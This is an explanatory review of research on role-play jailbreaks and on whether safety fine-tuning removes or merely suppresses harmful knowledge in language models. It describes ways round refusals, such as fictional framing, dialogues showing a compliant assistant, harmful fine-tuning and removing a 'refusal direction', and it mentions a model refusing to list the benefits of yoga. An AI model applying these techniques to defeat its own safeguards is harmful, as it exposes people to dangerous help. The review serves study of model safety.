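# Role-play jailbreaks and the harmful knowledge that safety fine-tuning leaves in language models

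## How a language model is trained, first to predict text and then to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to give an answer it would normally refuse. In a role-play jailbreak, the user gives the model a character to play or places the request in a fictional scene. These jailbreaks succeed often enough to raise the question of whether safety training removes dangerous knowledge from a model or only teaches the model to refuse.

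### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model works through a huge body of text and at each position gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that does come next. For a text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss (the number that training pushes down) is

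$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each term is the penalty for one token. The penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the total penalty.

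This formula doesn't measure whether a text is true or whether anyone should act on it. Each token counts equally, whether it comes from a chemistry textbook or a poisoner's speech in a crime novel. To predict either text well, the model has to learn whatever makes it predictable. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned how to multiply. They argue that the need to predict text also teaches a model to write as many different people and fictional characters.

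The text-prediction stage is large in practice too. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training process for models that the Allen Institute for AI publishes together with their training data. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finished with a shorter run on long documents. For the version with 32 billion parameters, this took about 47 days, and everything that followed took about nine. Those nine days include repeated runs of each later stage to choose its settings, so running each stage once would have taken less time.

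### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It can already serve as a crude assistant if the prompt looks like a transcript of a user talking to a helpful assistant, because the most likely continuation is then a helpful reply. Marks and colleagues mention earlier work that got this effect by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Developers want a more dependable assistant, so they train the model further.

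Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the pattern that many developers have since varied. Working at OpenAI from the base model GPT-3, they hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 prompts of this kind. This is supervised fine-tuning, and its loss is the same next-token loss as before, now applied to example answers. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the reward model's loss is

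$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score it gives and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more probable.

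The effect was large for so little data. Human raters preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues note that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of the labellers and the researchers who instructed them, not to human values in general.

Training recipes now differ widely. In many, an AI model rather than a person compares the answers. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs, without a separate reward model. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces the training stages of several open models. OLMo 2 was trained on example answers, then with direct preference optimisation, then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before the preference stage. One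 variant of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no training on example answers.

Models learn to refuse in the same way. Some of the example answers decline a harmful request, and in some of the ranked pairs the preferred answer is the one that declines. This part of the training is called safety fine-tuning, and it can weaken a model's other abilities. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers trained models to decline both unsafe requests and questions beyond their knowledge. When the safety examples came first, the models refused harmful requests at a high rate but lost much of their general ability and got more factual questions wrong. When the order was reversed, they kept their abilities and still refused both kinds of request. A developer who wants a useful product therefore cannot add refusal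 training without limit.

Base models are more likely to refuse harmful requests than they were a few years ago, so in some model families part of the refusal behaviour predates anything the developers would call fine-tuning. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes base models as next-token predictors that do not refuse harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that when three newer base models were given 200 harmful requests, Qwen refused 97.5% of them, LLaMA 47.5% and Ministral 29.5%. The paper's explanation is that developers now filter their pretraining data or mix in examples written with safety in mind. Olmo 3 partly fits this explanation, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data before the base model was finished.

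### One request in three settings

To a base model, a request for the steps of a dangerous chemical procedure is the opening of a document that could continue with an answer, a second question from the same forum thread, or a moderator's warning. Researchers who want to measure how base models handle such material therefore rewrite harmful requests as unfinished texts. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a standard base model produced the harmful continuation for 44% of these texts, compared with 11% for a model whose pretraining included safety measures. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a much lower baseline rate on a completion test, 9.89%, which fell to 2.92% and 1.01% in two versions whose pretraining included regular passages of reflection on safety. The two baselines differ too much for either to represent base models in general.

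A safety-trained chat model usually answers the same request with a short refusal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried 50 harmful requests on three small open models. When asked plainly, Llama 2 and Qwen3 gave no answers that a language-model grader counted as harmful help. Vicuna, which refuses less reliably, gave such answers to 24% of the requests.

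Then the researchers placed each request inside a science-fiction story and gave it to the same models. The grader now counted harmful help in 30% of cases for Llama 2, 32% for Vicuna and 50% for Qwen3. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) sets out to measure one proposed mechanism, in which the model's internal signal of harm stays strong while the model reads the request but fades just before the answer begins. All three models are small and two date from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to the largest current systems.

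### What a user can change

The story needed only a text box. Other ways around refusals depend on how much access a user has to the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers. A user controls the prompt and, through a programming interface, often the standing instructions that precede the conversation and the amount of randomness in the output. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) count changes to any of these as jailbreak attacks. Some companies also sell a fine-tuning service, in which the customer uploads example dialogues and can then use a privately adjusted copy of the model.

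An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and alter. Its user can do all of the above, and can also read and edit the model's internal activations or train it further, with no provider watching. Dolphin, for example, is a version of the open-weight model Mixtral that its makers trained further to remove the safety fine-tuning. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that Dolphin often gave high-quality answers to forbidden requests. Further training that undoes safety fine-tuning, deliberately or by accident, is called harmful fine-tuning. It does not always erase the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that three code-writing models complied with most harmful requests after such training, but a simple classifier reading their internal states could still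 separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly.

If the developer also publishes the base model, as the Allen Institute does, a user who wants a model without safety fine-tuning can download that one.

### Counting successes

The percentages in the story experiment are attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name misleads, since the rate counts requests and not attempts. Under a common rule, a request counts as answered if any one of $K$ attempts gets through. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

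$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If $p$ is 1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but 392 attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. In one comparison, researchers allowed their own method 392 answers per request and a rival method only one, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Llama 2 harmful requests without a jailbreak, fifty times each with the randomness turned up, and reached 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in a large earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though that study scored answers somewhat differently.

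That scoring is the job of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success. The cheapest judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one. Others are classifiers trained on human ratings, or language models that grade answers against written criteria. Nguyen and colleagues applied all three to the plain requests and to the story versions:

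| Model | Refusal phrases, plain | Refusal phrases, story | Classifier, plain | Classifier, story | Grader, plain | Grader, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Vicuna 7B | 30% | 78% | 4% | 0% | 24% | 32% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The story is a strong attack or a complete failure, depending on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so they could not tell which judge was wrong. The cause of the disagreement was easier to see for another attack, which translates requests into rarely used languages. The phrase search gave it 96.0% and the grader 2.7%, and 31 of 50 sampled Vicuna replies merely translated the request back into English.

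Studies with human labels do favour the stricter graders. Souly and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the phrase search overrated them by 0.48 on average. Their own method scores an answer as

$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

so that an answer which does not refuse, but is vague or incoherent, still gets close to nothing. Its average error was 0.01. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. One set held 330 answers that GPT-4o mini gave under eight attacks, including the story method above, with all outright refusals taken out. People had marked only 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. On that set one widely used judge was right in about two-thirds of the cases that it called successes, and the best judge wrongly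 passed 3.9% of the failures.

Such errors do not cancel out. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, a judge that catches a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly passes a share FPR of the failures will report, on average,

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other.

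A high refusal rate can also mislead. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model with no safety tuning in Hausa scored a perfect refusal rate on 500 harmful Hausa prompts. Most of the responses counted as refusals were failures to produce sensible Hausa, and the model was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless prompts. A refusal rate does not distinguish a model that declines to give dangerous information from one that has none to give.

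### The claim

One common explanation of role-play jailbreaks is that a model learns harmful content in pretraining, because the web contains it and next-token prediction rewards learning it. Safety fine-tuning then hides the content without removing it, and a story or a little more training brings it back out. On this account, the harm does not come from a wrong reward.

The rival explanation is that the training objective was misspecified, meaning it rewarded something other than what its designers wanted. For example, a reward model that scored eager compliance higher than caution could train a language model to help with requests that its developers wanted it to refuse.

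The claim that the danger comes from pretraining is hard to separate from the claim that it comes from a wrong reward. Ouyang and colleagues call next-token prediction itself "misaligned", since predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. On that reading, pretraining has the wrong objective, and the first claim is a version of the second. The claims are separate only if "wrong reward" means the rewards used in later stages of training. The first claim then has two testable consequences. The base model should already have the dangerous knowledge before any human or AI has ranked an answer, and removing dangerous documents from the pretraining text should remove knowledge that a better reward would leave in place.

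## How harmful knowledge and villain characters get into a model

Researchers have tested whether models pick up harmful content in pretraining by auditing web text and by prompting base models.

### Why prediction takes facts and authors

A model that has learned the boiling point of a solvent gets a smaller penalty on every page that mentions it, whether the page is a safety data sheet or a drug recipe. Knowing who is writing also lowers the penalty. Suppose the words "the vaccine is" appear equally often on health agencies' pages and in conspiracy forums, and the next word is always "safe" on the agencies' pages and "poison" in the forums. A model that ignores the author can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, and its average penalty is 0.69. If a second model uses the earlier sentences to tell which kind of page it is reading and gives the right word a probability of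 0.9, its average penalty is about 0.11. A model can lower its penalty in the same way wherever an author's opinions, mood or habits of speech affect the next word. To do this on the forum's pages, it has to learn what the regulars believe and how they talk.

Continuing a story takes the same skill. Marks and colleagues describe how the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a story about a woman who asks a former colleague for a job reference. He secretly wants the job himself and writes a lukewarm reference. To continue the story, a model has to keep track of what he wants and what she doesn't know. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters that a model learns to simulate. Each persona has its own traits, knowledge and manner, and a poisoner in a crime novel is as much a persona as a family doctor on a health site.

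### What the web contains

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, report that it supplied more than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens. They also cite an audit by Luccioni and Viviano (2021), who found hate speech on 2–6% of Common Crawl pages and sexually explicit material on about 2%, even after standard filtering. Because of hardware limits, the audit covered only 1% of the archive's files. It also relied on keywords, which cannot distinguish hateful pages from pages that discuss hatred.

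In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft tried to make that separation. They had GPT-4o label three million pages, one million each from Common Crawl and two cleaned datasets, C4 and FineWeb. A "topical" page, such as a news report on a riot or an ethical hacking tutorial, discusses something harmful without promoting it. A "toxic" page, such as a guide to fraud, promotes or assists harm. Toxic pages made up between 2.1% and 4.1% of each dataset, and topical pages between 3.4% and 10.6%. In a pretraining run the size of Olmo 3's, a toxic share of 2% would come to about 118 billion tokens.

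Mendu and colleagues checked these labels on 491 pages that two experts had labelled by hand. GPT-4o was right for 87% of the pages it labelled toxic, and it caught 79% of all the toxic pages. It did worse on hate and violence, largely because it confused news reports of hateful statements with the statements themselves. The team chose test pages rich in harmful material, so false alarms could make up a larger share of the pages labelled toxic on the open web, where most pages are harmless.

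*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), an earlier audit, looked at where such text comes from. It examined the training text of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which consisted of about eight million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful, rated 4.3% of the documents as toxic, compared with 2.1% in an open copy of the dataset. Although OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive Reddit communities, at least 40,000 of the documents had also been shared on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later put under quarantine, and 4,000 on WhiteRights, which Reddit banned.

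The audits found similar percentages but measured different things. Perspective API scores text for rudeness, and its scores tend to be too high for text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English. Mendu and colleagues looked for intent to promote harm. The similar percentages therefore only weakly confirm each other.

Dangerous knowledge is harder to audit than hateful language. Toxic pages can teach a model hateful voices and some criminal methods, but the chemistry and computer security that a capable attacker needs also appear in textbooks and manuals. An audit of this kind would label such documents, including the ethical hacking tutorial, safe or topical. A filter that removed every toxic page would leave them in place, so filters meant to remove dangerous knowledge have to select documents by subject.

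A sample may also miss a dangerous procedure that appears on only a few pages. Altemir Marinas and colleagues make the same point about rare clusters of toxic text. They indexed 1.5 terabytes of web text in French, German, Italian and Swiss German so that an auditor can search every document for an exact phrase within two seconds.

### What base models did with it in 2020

Two studies from 2020 tested whether base models reproduce such material. Their models are long obsolete and the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how models behaved before refusal training became routine.

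Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from the open copy of GPT-2's dataset, cut each in half and gave the first halves to five models, including GPT-3. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each first half. At least one continuation was toxic for 82–90% of the toxic first halves, depending on the model, and for 44–60% of the harmless ones.

These are any-of-$K$ rates with $K = 25$. If every prompt carried the same risk and each attempt were independent, a 50% chance over 25 attempts would mean about 2.7% per attempt. Most individual continuations were harmless.

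To test whether the training text was the cause, Gehman and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on about 150,000 more documents. Its rate of toxic continuations on harmless prompts fell from 48% to 23% after training on non-toxic documents and rose to 77% after training on toxic ones. But the non-toxic training did not remove what GPT-2 had already learned, since toxic prompts still produced a toxic continuation 59% of the time, down from 88%. The researchers asked whether a language model can ever fully forget its toxic pretraining data.

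GPT-1 had the highest toxicity rates of the five models, although its training data came from books, not web pages. Gehman and colleagues attribute this to toxic language in the books. Cleaning up web text would therefore not remove every source of villain characters.

The second study, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020), tested GPT-3's knowledge of extremism. When asked plain questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory, the model gave mostly accurate and neutral answers. McGuffie and Newhouse then repeated the questions, but first showed the model three sample questions with answers in the voice of a believer. GPT-3 now answered as a believer throughout, using the same detailed knowledge of the theory. In their earlier work with GPT-2, producing convincing extremist text had taken 10 to 12 hours of fine-tuning.

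McGuffie and Newhouse's study is qualitative. They published answers from their first or second attempt at each prompt, which limits cherry-picking, but they did not measure how often prompting GPT-3 to switch characters worked. Still, their example separates harmful knowledge from the character that uses it. GPT-3 could use its knowledge of QAnon to answer as either a neutral explainer or a believer, depending on a few lines of context. A developer who suppressed the believer would still have a model with that knowledge.

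### One model, many characters

Several writers have turned this observation into a general account of language models. Andreas (2022) argued that models infer what kind of author wrote a prompt and continue it accordingly. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared a base model to a simulator that can run many characters without being any of them. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described a chatbot's side of a conversation as role play.

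Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, claim no originality for the idea. They state it as a model, the persona selection model, and draw out its consequences. In their account, a language model learns a distribution over personas during pretraining, including many guesses about who "the Assistant" in a chat transcript might be, such as a helpful expert or a manipulator. Each later training example is evidence that raises the probability of characters who would give that answer and lowers the probability of the rest. The result is still a distribution rather than one fixed character, so the text of a conversation can shift it again. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why a prompt filled with sample dialogues in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests can overcome refusals. The dialogues are strong evidence that this particular Assistant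 complies.

Some of their evidence comes from models that generalise in odd ways. Researchers fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying there were 38 US states. Outdated bird names and a count of 38 states have little in common except the sort of person who would give both. Marks and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model broadly malicious.

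Other evidence comes from behaviour that developers are unlikely to have rewarded. Claude models sometimes write about "our ancestors". One running a vending business told a customer it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blazer. In a test of Claude Opus 4, researchers began the model's private reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, the stock goal of runaway AI in thought experiments and stories. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training would have encouraged this goal and conclude that the model drew on stories about AI. Models can therefore learn machine villains as well as human ones from pretraining text.

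Researchers also found a feature (a pattern of internal activity) in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active both when the model faced an ethical dilemma and when it read stories about characters in dilemmas. Features found in base models mostly carry over to the chat models built from them.

Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. A model could pick up "our ancestors" by copying a common phrase, with no character behind it. The bird-name result is harder to explain that way. Marks and colleagues point out a bias in the internal evidence. Features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so current methods may overrepresent them.

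Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. They describe a range of views. At one end, the model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it is closer to a physics engine, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.

In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, safety training changed what the model predicts even when the Assistant is not speaking. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one. The model continued with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the outcome that led to the harmful task 1% of the time. In many variants of the test, the base model mostly gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The result doesn't fit the view that the model is purely a text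 predictor, or the view that training changes only the Assistant. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations and do not choose between them.

Marks and colleagues also think it plausible that their account will become less accurate, because models learn the characters in pretraining and developers greatly expanded the later stages of training during 2025. They had not seen it become less accurate that year.

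### The account as a mixture

The character account has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a model's probability for a text is a weighted average over many sources, each of which writes in its own way:

$$p(\text{text}) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(\text{text})$$

Here $p_k(\text{text})$ is the probability that source $k$ would write the text, and $w_k$ is the weight of that source before the model has read anything. The weights add up to 1. Once the model has read some context $c$, Bayes' rule gives each source a new weight:

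$$w_k(c) = \frac{w_k \, p_k(c)}{\sum_j w_j \, p_j(c)}$$

A source gains weight when the context is more likely to have come from it than from the others.

A toy example shows how fast this can happen. It has two characters, a helpful assistant and a villain. The villain starts with a weight of 0.001, so he would write one text in a thousand. Each sentence of context is ten times likelier under him than under the assistant, so it multiplies the odds in his favour by ten. The last column repeats the calculation with a starting weight a thousand times smaller.

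| Sentences of context | Villain's weight, starting at 0.001 | Villain's weight, starting at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.091 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.9999 | 0.91 |

If each of an attacker's sentences is ten times likelier under the villain than under the assistant, making the villain a thousand times rarer means the attacker needs only three more sentences. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the villain's rarity. If the model replies with a refusal that is ten times likelier under the assistant, the refusal becomes part of the context and cancels one of the attacker's sentences.

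### A theorem about long enough prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this picture into a proof. They give every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and measure a model by the average score of the next sentence it would write. They then divide the model's distribution into a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

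$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

The theorem has three conditions. First, the bad part must have a weight $\alpha$ above zero. Second, it must stay distinguishable from the good part. When $P_-$ continues a text it has written, however long, the logarithm of the ratio of the next sentence's probability under $P_-$ to its probability under $P_+$ must average more than some fixed $\beta$. Third, the bad part's average score must be no higher than some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt.

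Under these conditions, for any margin $\epsilon > 0$, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. Its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof constructs the prompt by drawing sentences from $P_-$, as in the toy example, where $\alpha$ is 0.001 and $\beta$ is $\ln 10$, about 2.3. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 4.6, so five sentences are enough.

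Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If the developer starts the conversation with instructions to behave well, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system writes $n$ answers and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs $\log n / \beta$ more sentences. In the toy example, choosing the best of 100 answers means the attacker needs two more sentences. In a conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the model's well-behaved replies.

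They tested the idea on Llama 2. Nobody can extract the real $P_-$ from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show bad behaviour and used its sentences as prompts for the original chat model. For a behaviour they call agreeableness, their estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ predicted a change after about three sentences, and the chat model changed at about that point. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. Across the behaviours they tried, $\log(1/\alpha)$ lay between 18 and 30. This means the bad part is rarer than one in sixty million, but with their values of $\beta$, the first term of the formula is still no more than six sentences.

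### Where real models may differ

Real models may not meet the theorem's conditions, so it does not prove that anyone can jailbreak any model, although it is sometimes cited as proof of this.

The condition that $P_-$ stays bad after every prompt is the most demanding. Characters in real text change in response to events, and a villain may repent. A part of the model that behaves badly in most contexts but not all does not meet the condition. The requirement that each new sentence stays distinguishable can also fail. If the villain and the assistant write more and more alike as a text goes on, each sentence provides less evidence, and the logarithmic rule no longer holds. Wolf and colleagues note that this can change how the prompt length depends on $\alpha$.

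A chat model may also not behave like a reweighted mixture of authors. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making anthrax, without any chat format, the model changed the subject every time. A predictor that only picked likely authors would have continued the document. Researchers have also found features that appear only after safety and instruction training, including several related to refusal. In one study such features made up less than 1% of the total, but even a small new mechanism that reacts to the request itself could block the answer whichever character had the most weight. Any distribution can still be written as a mixture after the fact, so the open question is whether its parts stay separate in the way the theorem requires.

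The theorem also leaves out much that matters in an actual jailbreak. It shows that a suitable prompt exists, but an attacker has no access to $P_-$ and must find a substitute, as Wolf and colleagues did with their fine-tuned copy. It covers only the next sentence, while dangerous instructions take many. Its score measures behaviour rather than accuracy, so a model could satisfy the theorem by talking like a poisoner while getting the chemistry wrong. The model must also have learned the facts to give a useful answer.

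### The Waluigi effect

Training a model to play a good character could make the opposite character easier to call up, even if that character appears less often. Cleo Nardo published this conjecture in 2023 and called it the Waluigi effect, after the mischievous counterpart of Nintendo's hero Luigi. One argument for it is that a detailed description of a character who never lies also contains most of what is needed to describe one who always lies.

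In the mixture's terms, training lowers $\alpha$ but raises $\beta$. Suppose it cuts the toy villain's starting weight from one in a thousand to one in a billion and raises $\beta$ fivefold, so that each villainous sentence is now 100,000 times more likely under him than under the assistant. The villain then almost never appears unprompted, but two villainous sentences raise his weight to about 0.91, which took four before training.

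Wolf and colleagues found a hint of this. Their estimate of $\beta$ was about five times larger for the Llama 2 chat model than for its base model, on both behaviours they compared, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They also cite earlier work in which some undesirable behaviours became more common with more reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they leave the effect as a conjecture. Their estimates come from a stand-in for $P_-$, and expressing a disagreeable attitude is much milder than giving dangerous instructions, which a chat model's refusal training targets directly.

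## What safety fine-tuning changes and what it leaves in place

Safety fine-tuning starts with a model that has already learned dangerous facts and villainous characters. It could delete that material or only change when the model uses it. The model would refuse in both cases, so researchers have compared models' internals before and after fine-tuning. Most of their results suggest that fine-tuning suppresses the material rather than deleting it, but the clearest results come from small models and harmless tasks.

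### A wrapper over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, built models whose abilities they knew in advance. In the main experiment, they pretrained a small model on tasks such as counting how often a given letter occurs in a string of letters. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples were about the letter a and 0.1% were about b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b.

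In some of the fine-tuning strings, b occurred exactly once more than a, so a model could find the number of b's by counting a, as it had already learned to do, and adding one. Models that had rarely seen b in pretraining used this shortcut. They counted b correctly only when the pattern held, and they soon stopped giving correct counts of a, so they appeared to have lost that ability.

When Jain and colleagues deleted between 5 and 15 neurons from such a model, it counted a's correctly again and got worse at counting b's. They call the small transformation these neurons performed a wrapper. They also used linear probes, simple classifiers that read one piece of information from a model's internal state. In most of the fine-tuned models, a probe could still read the number of a's. The exception was a model that had rarely seen b and was fine-tuned with a larger learning rate, which moves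 the parameters further at each step. Fine-tuning can damage an old ability if its updates are large enough, although developers commonly use small learning rates.

A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding too much from probe results in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models. Behaviour that comes back is better evidence, so Jain and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned models to count a again. The ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in pretraining, and after about 3,000 if b had been rare. A comparison model that had learned only to count b needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a, and succeeded only with the larger learning rate. The old ability therefore saved much of the training when b had been common and about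 a third when it had been rare.

The team repeated the test with models that write short, simple stories on request. They pretrained a model on stories with features such as plot twists, fine-tuned it to stop writing twists, and then trained it to write them again. A control model was pretrained on stories without twists. The table gives the share of stories that a classifier judged to contain a twist, for the fine-tuning method that suppressed twists best.

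| Steps of retraining | Twists suppressed by fine-tuning | Twists absent from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Before retraining, the model that had once learned to write twists and the control behaved identically. After 30 steps, the first model was well ahead, but after 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Two other methods, at the same learning rate, hadn't fully suppressed the behaviour before retraining, leaving twists in 44% and 31% of stories.

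### Toxic components that preference training leaves behind

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in a real language model, GPT-2 medium. They trained it to be less toxic using direct preference optimisation on 24,576 pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic in each pair.

Much of a model's processing takes place in blocks of neurons. Each neuron has a trigger $k_i$ and a content vector $v_i$. If $x$ is the model's internal state when it reaches the block, the block adds

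$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

to that state. The function $f$ is close to zero unless the state matches the trigger. Each content vector makes some words more likely and others less likely. Lee and colleagues found vectors that favoured insults and swear words. Subtracting just one of them from the model's state lowered the average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305. Preference training lowered it to 0.208.

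Yet the training had hardly changed the toxic vectors, or any other parameter. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the model's internal state, so it matched the toxic triggers less closely. To test this explanation, the researchers amplified the triggers of seven toxic neurons in the trained model. Its toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to its level before the training, and it predicted ordinary text as well as before.

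Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that silencing toxic neurons explains only a small part of the drop in toxicity from preference training. They took GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral before preference training and set only the toxic neurons to the activity levels they had after it. This produced 24% of the drop in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two.

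The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. After training, slightly more than half of the neurons pushed the model away from toxic language, and the others pushed towards it. When Yang and colleagues copied the new activity levels of every neuron in the first group, toxicity in GPT-2 and Mistral fell more than it had under preference training. In Llama and Gemma, it fell 85% to 94% as much.

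The correction concerns how models avoid toxic language, since the content vectors in all four models were nearly the same before and after training. But it also limits what the seven-neuron experiment can show, because amplifying a few neurons can restore a behaviour even if training suppressed it by other means.

Lee and colleagues suggest why they found changes throughout the network while Jain and colleagues found a wrapper in a few neurons. Preference optimisation penalises departures from the original model, which favours many tiny changes over a few large ones. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. If this explanation is right, the form of the suppression depends on the training method.

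Toxicity is about how a model speaks, and neither toxicity study tested whether models keep the facts needed for a dangerous answer. Studies of chat models that refuse requests come closer to testing this.

### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents each token as an activation, a list of often thousands of numbers. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and compare the points that different requests produce.

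In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, researchers did this for 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and averaged the activations for each kind. The difference between the two averages is

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This vector, known as the refusal direction, points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. The researchers computed it at many places in the network and kept the version that best controlled refusals.

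Adding the direction $r$ to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, the information could be dangerous. Removing the part of each activation that lay along $r$ made the models answer harmful requests that they had nearly always refused. On a test set of 159 harmful requests, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79% after this change and to 7% without it. With its standard safety instructions before the conversation, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 23% after the change and to none without it. Without those instructions, it gave harmful answers to 80% after the change.

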